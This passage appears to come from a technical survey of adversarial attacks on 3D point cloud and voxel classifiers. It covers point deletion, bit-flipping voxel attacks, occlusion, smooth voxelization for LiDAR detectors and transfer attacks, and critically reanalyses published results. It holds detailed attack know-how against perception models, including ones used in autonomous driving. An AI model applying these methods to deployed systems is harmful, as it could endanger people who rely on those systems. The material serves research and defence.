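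The rest of the explanation is probably that critical points have good substitutes. When one is deleted from a dense cloud, a neighbour usually has nearly the same features, so the pooled value drops only slightly. Deleting 200 of 1,024 points at random removes both the best and the second-best point in a given channel only about 4% of the time ((200/1,024)²).

A white-box attacker can compute the critical points in one pass through the network, delete the most important ones, and recompute the set after each deletion to find the points that replace them. Because the critical set is small, Wicker and Kwiatkowska were able to make PointNet label a man in a winter coat as a plant by removing 32 of 2,048 points. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) still cites max pooling's reliance on a few critical points as a reason these models are vulnerable.

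PointNet++ and DGCNN combine information from neighbouring points, yet both lose about 25 to 30 percentage points of accuracy when chosen points are deleted, so max pooling over single points can't be the whole cause. Random deletion barely affects either network. Zheng and colleagues suggest that DGCNN holds up best because it captures more local and global structure, which can make up for missing parts.

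### Adding and deleting in recent tests

In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of attack on newly trained networks. To add points, they used Xiang and colleagues' attacks without a target. To remove points, they used the greedy procedure from the saliency work, deleting five points per step, according to the supplement. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Network | No attack | Scattered points added | Clusters added | Points deleted |
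|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 36.1% |
| PointNet++ | 89.1% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 58.8% |
| DGCNN | 90.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 58.1% |

The attack by Arya and colleagues fooled PointNet++ 97.0% of the time with 100 scattered points, so the 84.4% in the table does not show that the design is immune to them. In the rest of the table, adding points does far more damage than deleting them.

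Deleting points is the weakest of the three attacks on an undefended PointNet, but the strongest once the defender filters the input. Outlier removal, which deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, raised PointNet's accuracy from 0.0% to 80.9% against added scattered points and from 0.2% to 84.3% against added clusters. Against deletion, it raised accuracy only from 36.1% to 38.6%, because the filter cannot restore missing points.

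## Attacking voxel grids

Because a voxel grid has a fixed layout like an image, an attacker can run FGSM or PGD on a network such as VoxNet without changing the attack. A gradient step adds a little to some cells and subtracts a little from others, so a grid of full and empty cells ends up with occupancies like 0.06 and 0.94. These values are valid for a version of VoxNet that Maturana and Scherer trained on estimated probabilities of occupancy. But if preprocessing outputs only 0 or 1, no real object could produce such a grid.

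### An image attack on occupancy values

Su and colleagues ran the iterative attack from image research in a targeted form:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = Clip( s<sub>t</sub> + α · ∇<sub>s</sub> φ(s<sub>t</sub>, y′) )

Here s is the shape and φ(s, y′) is the network's score for the target class y′. The step uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, so cells with larger gradients change more. Because Clip also keeps each cell between 0 and 1, an empty cell can only gain occupancy and a full one can only lose it.

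Su and colleagues compared VoxNet and PointNet with a multi-view network, which classifies a shape from pictures taken from several sides. Gradients can't normally pass from the pictures back to the shape. They therefore built a version that takes a voxel grid and computes six pictures from it with a differentiable formula. The brightness of each pixel is 1 − e<sup>−v</sup>, where v is the total occupancy along the line of sight.

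The test used the first five test objects from each of ModelNet40's 40 classes. Each object had two targets, the class VoxNet rated least likely and the class the multi-view network rated least likely, for a total of 400 cases. Each case involved a search for the smallest ε between 0.001 and 0.9 that let the attack reach its target within 1,000 steps.

| Network | Examples found, out of 400 | Mean smallest ε | Accuracy without attack |
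|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 379 | 0.045 | 86.8% |
| VoxNet | 370 | 0.061 | 85.6% |
| Multi-view, pretrained on ImageNet | 399 | 0.006 | 88.2% |
| Multi-view, not pretrained | 290 | 0.041 | 84.4% |

The rendering formula may explain why the pretrained multi-view network is so easy to fool, because it adds up small changes along each line of sight. If the attacker raises each of the 30 empty cells along a line by only 0.006, the total is 0.18 and the pixel's brightness rises from 0 to about 0.16 before the image reaches the network. But the formula can't be the full explanation, because the same network without pretraining was much harder to fool. Su and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

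The failures are odd because ε = 0.9 lets an attacker make any empty cell nine-tenths full and any full cell nine-tenths empty, which is nearly enough to turn a chair into any other object. The cause is probably a weak search. The step size α was one millionth, so after 1,000 steps a cell has moved by only a thousandth of its average gradient, however large ε is. The means also exclude the failures, so the figure of 0.041 for the multi-view network without pretraining omits its 110 hardest cases.

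### Was PointNet really more robust?

Su and colleagues conclude that PointNet is more robust than the two networks that take voxels, but their attack succeeded slightly more often on PointNet than on VoxNet, and with a smaller ε. They correctly warn that the values of ε are not comparable, because ε limits the shift of a coordinate for PointNet and the change in occupancy for VoxNet, so these results are not numerical evidence for or against their conclusion. The choice of targets also makes the comparison less reliable. The targets were the least likely classes for the two voxel networks, so PointNet may have had easier ones.

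The conclusion seems to rest on the pictures. Su and colleagues drew each cell at a size that matched its occupancy, so a cell with a value of 0.006 is an invisible speck. In the supplement they had to take the cube root of each change, which turns 0.006 into 0.18, before the changes showed up. A shift of 0.045 in a point cloud is easier to see, since it is roughly the distance between neighbouring points. (The 379 successes are hard to square with Xiang and colleagues' view that this attack was ineffective against PointNet, unless they had the size of the shifts in mind.)

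But voxel changes this small are useless against a binary network, because rounding erases them. The smallest ε for VoxNet had a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.057, so at most 6 of the 370 examples could have needed a change of 0.5 or more. Rounding would restore the original grid in all the others.

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports that rounding also erases the small changes attacks make to black-and-white images. An attacker can make each step large enough to flip a pixel, but a gradient attack changes nearly every pixel at once, so it then flips far too many. Even attacks designed to change few pixels flipped a large and visible number of them.

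*Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) uses rounding as a defence for ordinary images, with a threshold of 128 on the scale from 0 to 255. Slight changes can then matter only in pixels that start close to 128. A binary voxel grid has no such cells, because 0 and 1 are as far from the threshold as possible.

### Flipping whole cells

On a binary grid, the attacker has one move per cell, which is to flip it. The value goes from x<sub>i</sub> to 1 − x<sub>i</sub>, a change of 1 − 2x<sub>i</sub>. That is +1 for an empty cell and −1 for a full one. If g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the loss with respect to the cell, the linear approximation behind FGSM predicts that a flip changes the loss by

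g<sub>i</sub> (1 − 2x<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose three cells have the gradients (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and the first is full while the other two are empty.

| Cell | Now | Gradient | Change in value | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | empty | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | empty | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |

Only flipping the third cell helps the attacker. The first cell has the largest gradient, but the loss would rise only if the cell became fuller, and it is already full. A sign step with ε = 0.1 also changes only the third cell, because clipping keeps the first two at their original values, but it raises the third only to 0.1. An attacker who may flip up to k cells chooses those with the highest predicted change in loss, leaving out any for which the prediction is not positive.

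As with JSMA on voxels, the prediction can be wrong. For example, if filling a cell to occupancy v changes the loss by 0.3v − 0.5v², the slope at v = 0 is 0.3, the same as for the third cell, but filling the cell completely lowers the loss by 0.2. The attacker can check a flip by running the network on the flipped grid. Checking every cell of a 30 × 30 × 30 grid takes 27,000 runs, so it makes sense to check only the flips predicted to raise the loss. Flips also affect one another, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient as the grid changes.

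*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) applies almost the same rule to the bits in memory that hold the network's weights, and leaves the input unchanged. Adding the sign of the gradient to a bit could produce 2 or −1, so the attack flips a bit only where the sum is still 0 or 1.

### The Binary Voxel Attack

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, built an attack on voxel grids entirely out of flips. They needed it to compare an ordinary voxel classifier with a weight-space classifier, which fits a small network to each shape and then reads that network's parameters instead of the grid. The attacker looks for a binary mask δ, with a 1 for every cell to flip:

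maximise loss(x ⊕ δ) subject to ‖δ‖<sub>0</sub> = B

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so a 1 in the mask turns a full cell empty and an empty cell full. For values of 0 and 1, x ⊕ δ equals x + δ(1 − 2x). Its slope with respect to δ is 1 − 2x, so the gradient for each entry of the mask is g<sub>i</sub>(1 − 2x<sub>i</sub>), the same as the flip rule.

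A gradient step on the mask would make its entries fractional, and rounding after every step would erase the progress. Shor and colleagues avoid this with a technique from video compression that keeps two masks, one binary and one real-valued:

1. Flip the cells marked in the binary mask, run the network and compute the gradient.
2. Apply the gradient step to the real-valued mask.
3. Round the real-valued mask to get the next binary mask.

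The real-valued mask accumulates small steps until they add up to a flip. It also lets the attack reverse an earlier choice. For example, if the attacker may flip only one of two cells, P and Q, and always flips the one with the larger mask entry, the attack switches from P to Q once later steps make Q's entry larger.

| Iteration | Gradient for P | Gradient for Q | Real-valued mask (P, Q) | Cell to flip next |
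|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.3) | Q |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | (0.6, 0.3) | P |

On the original grid, flipping Q looks better than flipping P. Once Q is flipped, the gradient shows that P matters more, so the attack flips Q back and flips P instead. If each flip were permanent, the attacker could not undo the flip of Q.

Shor and colleagues tested the attack on ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet, using grids of 15 × 15 × 15 cells (3,375 cells). The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the number of flips grew. Their exact figures are for the weight-space classifier, which was harder to attack with gradients. They ran four versions of the attack on it, and the table gives its lowest accuracy across the four.

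| Cells flipped | Share of the grid | Accuracy of the weight-space classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.4% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 66.0% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 55.7% |
| 200 | 5.9% | 41.0% |

Measuring these changes as a share of the grid understates them, because most cells in a voxel grid are empty. A tabletop 12 cells square and one cell thick has 144 full cells, so 200 flips could delete it with 56 left over. Each cell is also a fifteenth of the grid's width, so even a single flip is a visible block. The budget counts only the number of flips, so a cell filled next to the surface counts the same as one filled in mid-air, although a viewer would notice the floating cell at once.

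Su and colleagues attacked voxel grids in 2018, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska did so in 2019 by removing occupied cells from the grid. Shor and colleagues overlook this work when they state that, to their knowledge, nobody had attacked voxel grids before. The Binary Voxel Attack differs from both earlier attacks in using gradients to fill and empty cells while keeping the grid binary throughout.

### Hiding part of the object

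Wicker and Kwiatkowska only let voxels flip from full to empty, as if something had hidden part of the object. Their algorithm, iterative salience occlusion, treats a voxel grid or point cloud as a set of occupied locations and looks for the smallest subset whose removal changes the label.

An object with 1,000 full cells has about 10<sup>301</sup> sets of cells that could be removed, so the algorithm concentrates on critical cells. In VoxNet, a cell is critical if its response after the convolutions is the highest in its pooling region. But convolution spreads the influence of every full cell, so all of them matter to some degree. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore ranked the cells and called the top quarter critical. They chose a quarter to match PointNet, where they counted about 450 to 500 critical points in a cloud of 2,048.

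The algorithm repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. Find the critical elements of the current input and rank them.
2. Go down the list and remove each element, unless its removal would raise the probability of the correct class. Stop when the label changes.
3. Go through everything removed so far, and put back each element that can return without restoring the correct label.
4. Start again from the original input with a different order.

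The third step keeps the change small by putting back cells that didn't need to be removed. Suppose the algorithm removes cells a, b and c, and the label changes when c is removed. If the label is still wrong after the algorithm puts a back, a stays in the grid. If putting b back restores the correct label, the algorithm removes b again. The final change is then the removal of b and c.

#### What the guarantee covers

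According to a theorem by Wicker and Kwiatkowska, the algorithm finds the smallest removal that works, if one exists, provided that it tries every order of the critical elements. A critical set of 450 points has about 10<sup>1000</sup> orders. In the experiments, the search stopped after 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40, so smaller removals than the ones it found may exist.

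The condition in the second step also seems to leave a gap in the proof. For example, the correct class might have a probability of 0.80, which rises to 0.85 without cell a and to 0.83 without cell b, but drops to 0.30 without both. Removing both cells would change the label, but the algorithm does not remove either one first, so it can miss the pair in every order.

#### Results

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained VoxNet and PointNet on both ModelNet collections and on objects cut out of KITTI, a set of laser scans recorded by a car. They then attacked 200 test objects in each case. The table shows accuracy after they removed part of the occupied input.

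| Network and data | Nothing hidden | 25% hidden at random | 25% hidden by the algorithm | 50% hidden by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% | 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1% | 84.0% | 27% | 5% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 4.1% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |

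The worst case was VoxNet on ModelNet40, where hiding at most 6.5% of the occupied input reduced accuracy to 0%. PointNet never came close to this figure, although the abstract attributes it to "these networks" in general. Wicker and Kwiatkowska explain that when PointNet loses critical points, other points replace them.

Random removal also harms VoxNet more, and redundancy may again be the reason. A full cell stands for all the points inside it, so deleting the cell has the same effect as deleting all those points. Removing a quarter of the cells is therefore a harsher test than removing a quarter of the points, so the table overstates the difference between the two designs.

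The algorithm doesn't need gradients. Without access to PointNet's internals, an attacker can find the critical points by deleting each point in turn and checking whether the output changes. On KITTI, this gave the same accuracies as the white-box version but took an average of 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1. For VoxNet, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 1.2.

A removal attack always leaves a valid binary grid, but the result may not look like real occlusion. A lamp post in front of a car hides one connected strip of it, whereas the attack may remove single cells from all over the object.

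### Turning points into cells

These attackers edit the grid directly, but someone who tampers with a scan changes the points. The program then converts the points into cells by dividing each coordinate by the cell width L and rounding down. The rounding makes the gradient with respect to a point's position zero almost everywhere.

If a grid has 30 cells across a width of 2, each cell is about 0.067 wide. A shift of 0.01 along one axis moves a randomly placed point into a new cell about 15% of the time (0.01/0.067). An attacker who can choose the direction of the shift doubles the chance to 30%, because the point can cross the boundary on either side. If the attacker can do this on all three axes, about 66% of the points can reach a new cell (1 − 0.7³).

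These figures assume that the points are scattered evenly within their cells. Points on a flat surface that lines up with the grid instead cross a cell boundary together. If a tabletop lies 0.005 below a boundary, raising all its points by 0.01 moves the whole top up by one layer of cells. The same shift leaves the grid unchanged if the tabletop lies in the middle of a layer.

Some networks store the average position of the points in each cell instead of a 0 or 1. This gives the attacker a gradient, but it is the same for every point in a cell and doesn't account for points that leave the cell. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) shifted points by up to 7 cm along such gradients. After the program sorted the points into cells again, one detector's score even rose to 103% of its original value.

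### Smooth substitutes for the cell boundary

An attacker can get a useful gradient by replacing the hard boundary between cells with a gradual one. The simplest way is to split each point's count among several cells. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes splitting it among the eight cells whose centres surround the point, giving closer cells more weight. The weights vary smoothly with the point's position, but the resulting counts differ from the true ones, which made it harder to design an object that still worked when the real system counted the points. The attack therefore uses a substitute based on the tanh function, which stays closer to the true counts. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) makes the same change for an attack on systems that combine cameras and LiDAR. In its example, the tanh version gives the cell containing the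 point a weight of 1.0, the correct value.

Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, use a similar S-shaped curve. Along one axis, a point at distance d from the centre of a cell, measured in cell widths, belongs to the cell to the degree

r = 1 / (1 + e<sup>λ(d − 0.5)</sup>)

where λ sets how steep the curve is at the boundary, and the values for the three axes are multiplied together. The table follows a point as it leaves a cell whose centre is at 0.5 and whose boundary is at 1, with λ = 20.

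| Position of the point | True membership | Linear weight | S-shaped weight | Steepness of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The linear weight has the same slope everywhere, so a point in the middle of a cell gets as large a gradient as one near the boundary. The S-curve is steep close to the boundary and nearly matches the true value everywhere else. The points that can change the grid therefore get the largest gradients.

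A cell is full if it contains at least one point, so the attack also needs a smooth version of "at least one". Tao and colleagues compute the occupancy of a cell as

o = 1 − Π (1 − r<sub>n</sub>)

where n runs over the points that could be in the cell after the next step. If two points belong to a cell to the degrees 0.5 and 0.4, its occupancy is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If one of them is firmly inside, the occupancy is close to 1 whatever the other does, so moving the other point out has almost no effect. This is also true of the real grid.

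### When the active cells change with the input

Ordinary 3D convolution spends most of its computation on empty space. Sparse convolution computes outputs only at occupied cells, which makes it practical for scans of whole rooms or streets. But the input then determines which calculations the network performs. After an attacker computes a gradient for one set of occupied cells and moves the points, the network runs on a different set. Tao and colleagues call this a lagged gradient.

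They write the output of a sparse convolution at a cell as

f′ = o · Σ W f

where o is 1 for a full cell and 0 for an empty one, and the sum is the usual weighted total of the features in the surrounding cells. By the product rule, a small movement of the points changes f′ by

o · (change in the sum) + (change in o) · (the sum)

The ordinary attack treats o as a constant, so it drops the second term. For an empty cell, the first term is also zero, so the attacker gets no information about what would happen if the cell became active.

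Suppose the sum at an empty cell would be 3, and a point in the next cell is 0.05 cell widths from the boundary between them. The ordinary gradient is zero. With the S-curve, the occupancy of the empty cell rises at a rate of 3.9 per cell width as the point approaches, so the second term is 3.9 × 3 ≈ 12. The attacker then knows that pushing this point across the boundary would switch on a large output. The attack calculates this only for empty cells that a point could reach in one step, which increases the number of cells in the calculation by about half.

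The first tests were on networks that label each point in a room scan as wall, chair, floor or another class. The table gives results for ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, with cells 2 cm wide. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, and was 72.2% without an attack. The radial basis function is another smooth substitute, in which a point's influence falls off with the square of its distance from the centre of the cell.

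| Attack | ε = 0.5 cm | ε = 1 cm | ε = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 71.2% | 70.1% | 57.3% |
| Ordinary gradient | 60.4% | 55.5% | 38.7% |
| Dynamics-aware, linear weights | 68.1% | 60.2% | 32.6% |
| Dynamics-aware, radial basis function | 36.1% | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| Dynamics-aware, S-shaped curve | 25.8% | 11.5% | 5.8% |

The choice of substitute matters, because a poor approximation of the boundary can make an attack weaker than using no approximation. At the two smaller budgets, the attack with linear weights did worse than the attack with the ordinary gradient, which ignores changes of cell.

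A budget of half a centimetre is enough to do such damage on a 2 cm grid because an attacker who knows which way to push the points can move most of them into different cells. If the points are evenly scattered, half lie within half a centimetre of a boundary along any given axis, and seven-eighths do along at least one axis. Random shifts of the same size move far fewer points across, and they don't favour the crossings that reduce the network's accuracy.

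The advantage was much smaller on ModelNet40, where the network labels whole objects and the cells are 0.05 wide. Accuracy without an attack was about 92%.

| Attack | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 85.7% | 79.1% | 41.7% | 6.5% |
| Point-shifting attack (Xiang and colleagues) | 84.4% | 72.6% | 35.9% | 5.5% |
| The attack by Tsai and colleagues | 82.6% | 59.3% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
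| Ordinary gradient | 83.1% | 64.1% | 25.9% | 3.8% |
| Dynamics-aware | 82.5% | 55.2% | 19.1% | 3.1% |

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each cell stores. On ModelNet40 the cells also held point coordinates, so the ordinary attack already had a fairly good path for its gradient. On ScanNet the cells held only colours, and they had to add coordinates before the ordinary attack could run at all. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) extends the method to other networks whose calculations depend on the input, using the same smooth conversion between points and cells.

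Tao and colleagues report that the changes on ModelNet40 are also visible at every budget in the table. At a budget of 0.1, or two cell widths, random shifts alone cut accuracy by more than half, which means much of the damage at that budget can be done without gradients.

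## Attacks on 3D models whose parameters are unknown

Most of the attacks on points and voxels so far follow gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the model's parameters. An attacker without them can make an example on a source model and hope that it transfers to the victim, or query the victim many times and adjust the example based on its outputs. A transfer attack needs a suitable source model, but it sends the victim only the finished example, so the victim's owner has no unusual queries to notice.

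### Why examples transfer between image models

Two networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features, so their gradients partly agree. If the source is again the linear model with weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.25) and the victim has weights (0.4, −0.6, −0.2), the signs agree for two of the three inputs. A sign step of size ε computed on the source raises the wrong class's score by 1.75ε on the source and by 0.4ε + 0.6ε − 0.2ε = 0.8ε on the victim.

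If the correct class leads by 0.1 on both models, the source model misclassifies the input once ε reaches about 0.057, and the victim model does so once ε reaches 0.125. An attack that uses a full budget of 0.15 therefore fools both models, while one that looks for the smallest change stops at about 0.057 and produces an example that doesn't transfer.

An attack on an image can transfer even if the source's and victim's weights agree in sign only slightly more often than not. Suppose both models have weights of size 0.01 on all 150,528 values of a colour image, and 60% of the signs agree. Shifting every value by one brightness level (1/255) in the direction of the source's sign raises the source's score by 5.9 and the victim's by a fifth as much, about 1.2. A point cloud of 1,024 points has only 3,072 coordinates, so raising the victim's score by the same amount requires a much larger change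 to each one.

### The first tests on point clouds

Xiang and colleagues tested the adversarial point clouds they had made using PointNet on four other networks. Two of these were also PointNets, one trained on augmented data (randomly varied copies of the shapes) and one trained from different random starting weights. Each cloud was aimed at a chosen class, but the other networks assigned that class to hardly any of them, so the table counts any wrong label as a success.

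| Change to the cloud | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, augmented data | PointNet, different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Added points, Chamfer penalty | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three small objects | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

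Shifted points rarely fool even a second PointNet of the same design, so they must depend on the source model's exact parameters. Clusters fool the other PointNets almost half the time but work much less often on PointNet++ and DGCNN. They probably exploit PointNet's max pooling, in which a few points in an unusual place can supply many of the maxima. Clusters also change the point cloud much more than the shifts do.

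Xiang and colleagues suggest that the low rates may come from special properties of 3D models, which a defender could use. For the shifted points, the search for the smallest change is at least as likely a cause. Their loss stops rewarding further change once the target class scores as high as the source class, much as the attacker in the linear example stops at 0.057.

### Why the published rates are hard to compare

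Liu and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between PointNet and PointNet++ on their 16 clearly different classes. Of the one-step examples that fooled PointNet, 30.6% also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of the ten-step examples. They attribute the gap to the repeated steps overfitting to the source model, the same explanation that had been given for images.

The two percentages have different denominators, because the one-step attack fooled PointNet on 39.8% of the clouds and the ten-step attack on 74.2%. Multiplying the source model's fooling rate by the transfer rate gives the share of all attacked clouds that fooled both networks. That share is 0.398 × 0.306 ≈ 12.2% for one step and 0.742 × 0.147 ≈ 10.9% for ten steps. The table gives the same calculation for the other pairs, including an adversarially trained PointNet.

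| Source → victim | One step: of successes | One step: of all clouds | Ten steps: of successes | Ten steps: of all clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet → PointNet++ | 30.6% | 12.2% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| PointNet++ → PointNet | 29.3% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Adversarially trained PointNet → PointNet | 62.0% | 4.5% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| PointNet → adversarially trained PointNet | 11.8% | 4.7% | 11.7% | 8.7% |

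When all clouds are counted, the one-step attack loses nearly all of its lead in the first two rows and falls behind in the last two. This measure matters to an attacker who can send only one example per object.

Overfitting may still contribute to the gap, but the selection of examples could produce much of it by itself. A weak attack succeeds mainly on clouds near a decision boundary, which are probably easy to push over another network's boundary too. The one-step perturbations were also larger, with an average L2 norm of 1.0 on PointNet against 0.6 for ten steps. The 62.0% in the third row is also uncertain because it comes from fewer than 100 examples.

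The choice of denominator hardly affects the figures from Xiang and colleagues, because nearly all of their shifted clouds and three-cluster clouds had fooled the source model.

### Momentum on points

Zhang and colleagues adapted the momentum method from image attacks. Their plain attack moves the whole cloud along its gradient, scaled to length 1, in the direction that lowers the correct class's output. The momentum version follows a running total of these scaled gradients:

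g<sub>t+1</sub> = μ · g<sub>t</sub> + ∇f<sub>y</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) / ‖∇f<sub>y</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>)‖<sub>2</sub>

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − α · g<sub>t+1</sub>

Here f<sub>y</sub> is the output for the correct class and μ is usually 1. The image version divides by the L1 norm and then takes the sign of the total, but this version uses the total itself.

They report the victim's accuracy on the same clouds before and after the attack, a third way of measuring transfer. All the examples in the table had fooled their source model, with the unsquared Chamfer distance limited to 0.03.

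| Source → victim | Plain attack: before → after | Momentum: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet → PointNet++ | 94.6% → 94.2% | 80.3% → 5.5% |
| PointNet → DGCNN | 88.6% → 87.0% | 90.1% → 4.8% |
| PointNet++ → PointNet | 89.8% → 83.0% | 91.4% → 2.3% |
| PointNet++ → DGCNN | 84.4% → 81.6% | 93.7% → 2.8% |
| DGCNN → PointNet | 92.6% → 87.5% | 80.8% → 9.1% |
| DGCNN → PointNet++ | 95.9% → 94.6% | 71.2% → 19.7% |

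The effect is far bigger than on images, where momentum roughly doubled the transfer from Inception v3 to other undefended networks. Longer steps may explain part of the difference. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the running total grows by 1 each time, so the steps have lengths α, 2α, 3α and so on. After ten steps, the plain attack has moved the cloud by 10α and the momentum attack by 55α. In the image version, taking the sign keeps every step the same size. Both attacks on points have a limit of 0.03, but the tables don't show how much of that limit each attack used, so the momentum attack's perturbations may be larger.

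The two columns also describe different sets of clouds. PointNet++ starts at 94.6% in one and 80.3% in the other, although both sets come from attacks on PointNet. Some of the sets may be small, since as few as 198 clouds could produce all four momentum percentages for DGCNN as the source.

Even so, the experiment weakens the idea that point cloud networks are naturally safe from transferred attacks. The three networks misclassified few of the plain adversarial examples but most of those generated with momentum.

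### Transfer between point clouds and pixel grids

Adversarial examples can also transfer from one kind of data to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a point, using its position as x and y and its brightness as z. To convert back, they moved each point to the nearest pixel position, averaged the brightness of points that landed on the same pixel, and set empty pixels to zero. They trained a PointNet on the clouds and a small convolutional network on the images, and both were about 99% accurate.

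Attacking the PointNet reduced its accuracy to 21%. After conversion to images, the same adversarial point clouds reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.8%. Attacks on the convolutional network hardly transferred to the PointNet, which classified 98.9% of the converted clouds correctly even when the convolutional network misclassified every image.

The conversion probably causes some of this difference. If a point on a white stroke moves sideways into the next pixel, it leaves a black gap. If a black background point moves onto the stroke, averaging turns a white pixel grey. The digit can therefore lose its shape even if the two networks share no weakness, and Zhang and colleagues say the converted images look less natural than real digits. Moving the points by the same distances in random directions would show how much harm the conversion does. Image attacks, by contrast,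 change only brightness, so the converted points move only along the z axis and no gaps appear.

Xiang and colleagues ran a similar test with a different conversion. They attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, with FGSM, then turned each altered image into pure black and white and sampled 256 points from the digit as input for a PointNet. They also gave the black-and-white images to LeNet. The table shows accuracy.

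| ε | LeNet, grey images | LeNet, black-and-white images | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 70.7% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.3 | 18.7% | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 28.0% | 63.8% |

At ε = 0.3, rounding the images to black and white raises LeNet's accuracy by 67.5 percentage points, and switching to PointNet adds another 10.6. Rounding therefore accounts for about 86% of the total gain, although the paper concludes that PointNet's structure is more robust than a traditional convolutional network's.

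The sharp fall at ε = 0.5 fits this explanation. If the threshold lies halfway between black and white, a change of less than 0.5 can flip only the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke, whereas a change of 0.5 can flip any pixel, even one that starts out pure black or pure white.

The remaining 10.6 points aren't evidence that PointNet resists attack either, because the attacker used only LeNet's gradients and the examples went through two conversions before reaching PointNet. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their PointNet digit classifier directly, it misclassified four out of five digits.

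### Making an example depend less on its source

Later attacks are designed to avoid changes that work only on the source model. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare several of these attacks with their own.

AdvPC, by Hamdi and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a point cloud into a short code and rebuilds the cloud from it. The attack searches for a change to the cloud that fools the source model both before and after this rebuilding. Rebuilding would probably undo a change that moves only a few points in a pattern suited to the source model's parameters, so the attack has to find a coarser one. Coarser changes are more likely to fool other networks.

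PF-Attack, by He and colleagues, randomly splits the perturbation into sub-perturbations and optimises them together with the whole. Without this step, a perturbation can depend on a precise combination of hundreds of small shifts to fool one network. If random parts of it also push towards a wrong label, it should remain more effective when another network responds differently to some of the shifts.

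AOF, a third attack, changes the low-frequency part of the shape. It mostly moves points in ways that vary slowly over the surface, so neighbouring points move together.

#### Attacking the features that networks share

Pang and colleagues start from the observation that different networks rely on the same regions of an object. For an aeroplane, the 200 most important points lie mostly on the nose, wings and tail whichever network ranks them. Their attack, critical feature guidance (CFG), therefore targets the features inside the source model that matter most for the decision, in addition to its final scores. It works in two steps:

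1. Choose a middle layer and use the gradient of the output to give every feature there an importance G.
2. Add the term Σ G · A(x′) to the loss that the attack minimises, where A(x′) is the value of each feature for the altered cloud.

For example, suppose three features have the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and their importances are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3. The sum is 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 1.15. Lowering the first feature by 1 reduces the sum by 0.6, while lowering the second by 1 reduces it by only 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on lowering the first feature. It also pushes up the third feature, which counts against the correct class.

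Of DGCNN's layers, the second convolution layer gave the best transfer. Pang and colleagues explain that the first layer has not yet extracted the features that decide the class, while the later layers contain features specific to DGCNN.

Nearly all the gain comes from the feature term. For adversarial examples made on PointNet with a budget of 0.18, adding the term raised the success rate on DGCNN from 0.2% to 37.5%, and on the multi-scale version of PointNet++ from 13.2% to 72.8%.

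#### A comparison under one budget

The next table comes from the same experiments, on 250 ModelNet40 objects. Every attack has an L∞ budget of ε = 0.18, and PointNet++ here is the simpler single-scale version. 3D-Adv is Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack, and GeoA³ is the attack that preserves local curvature.

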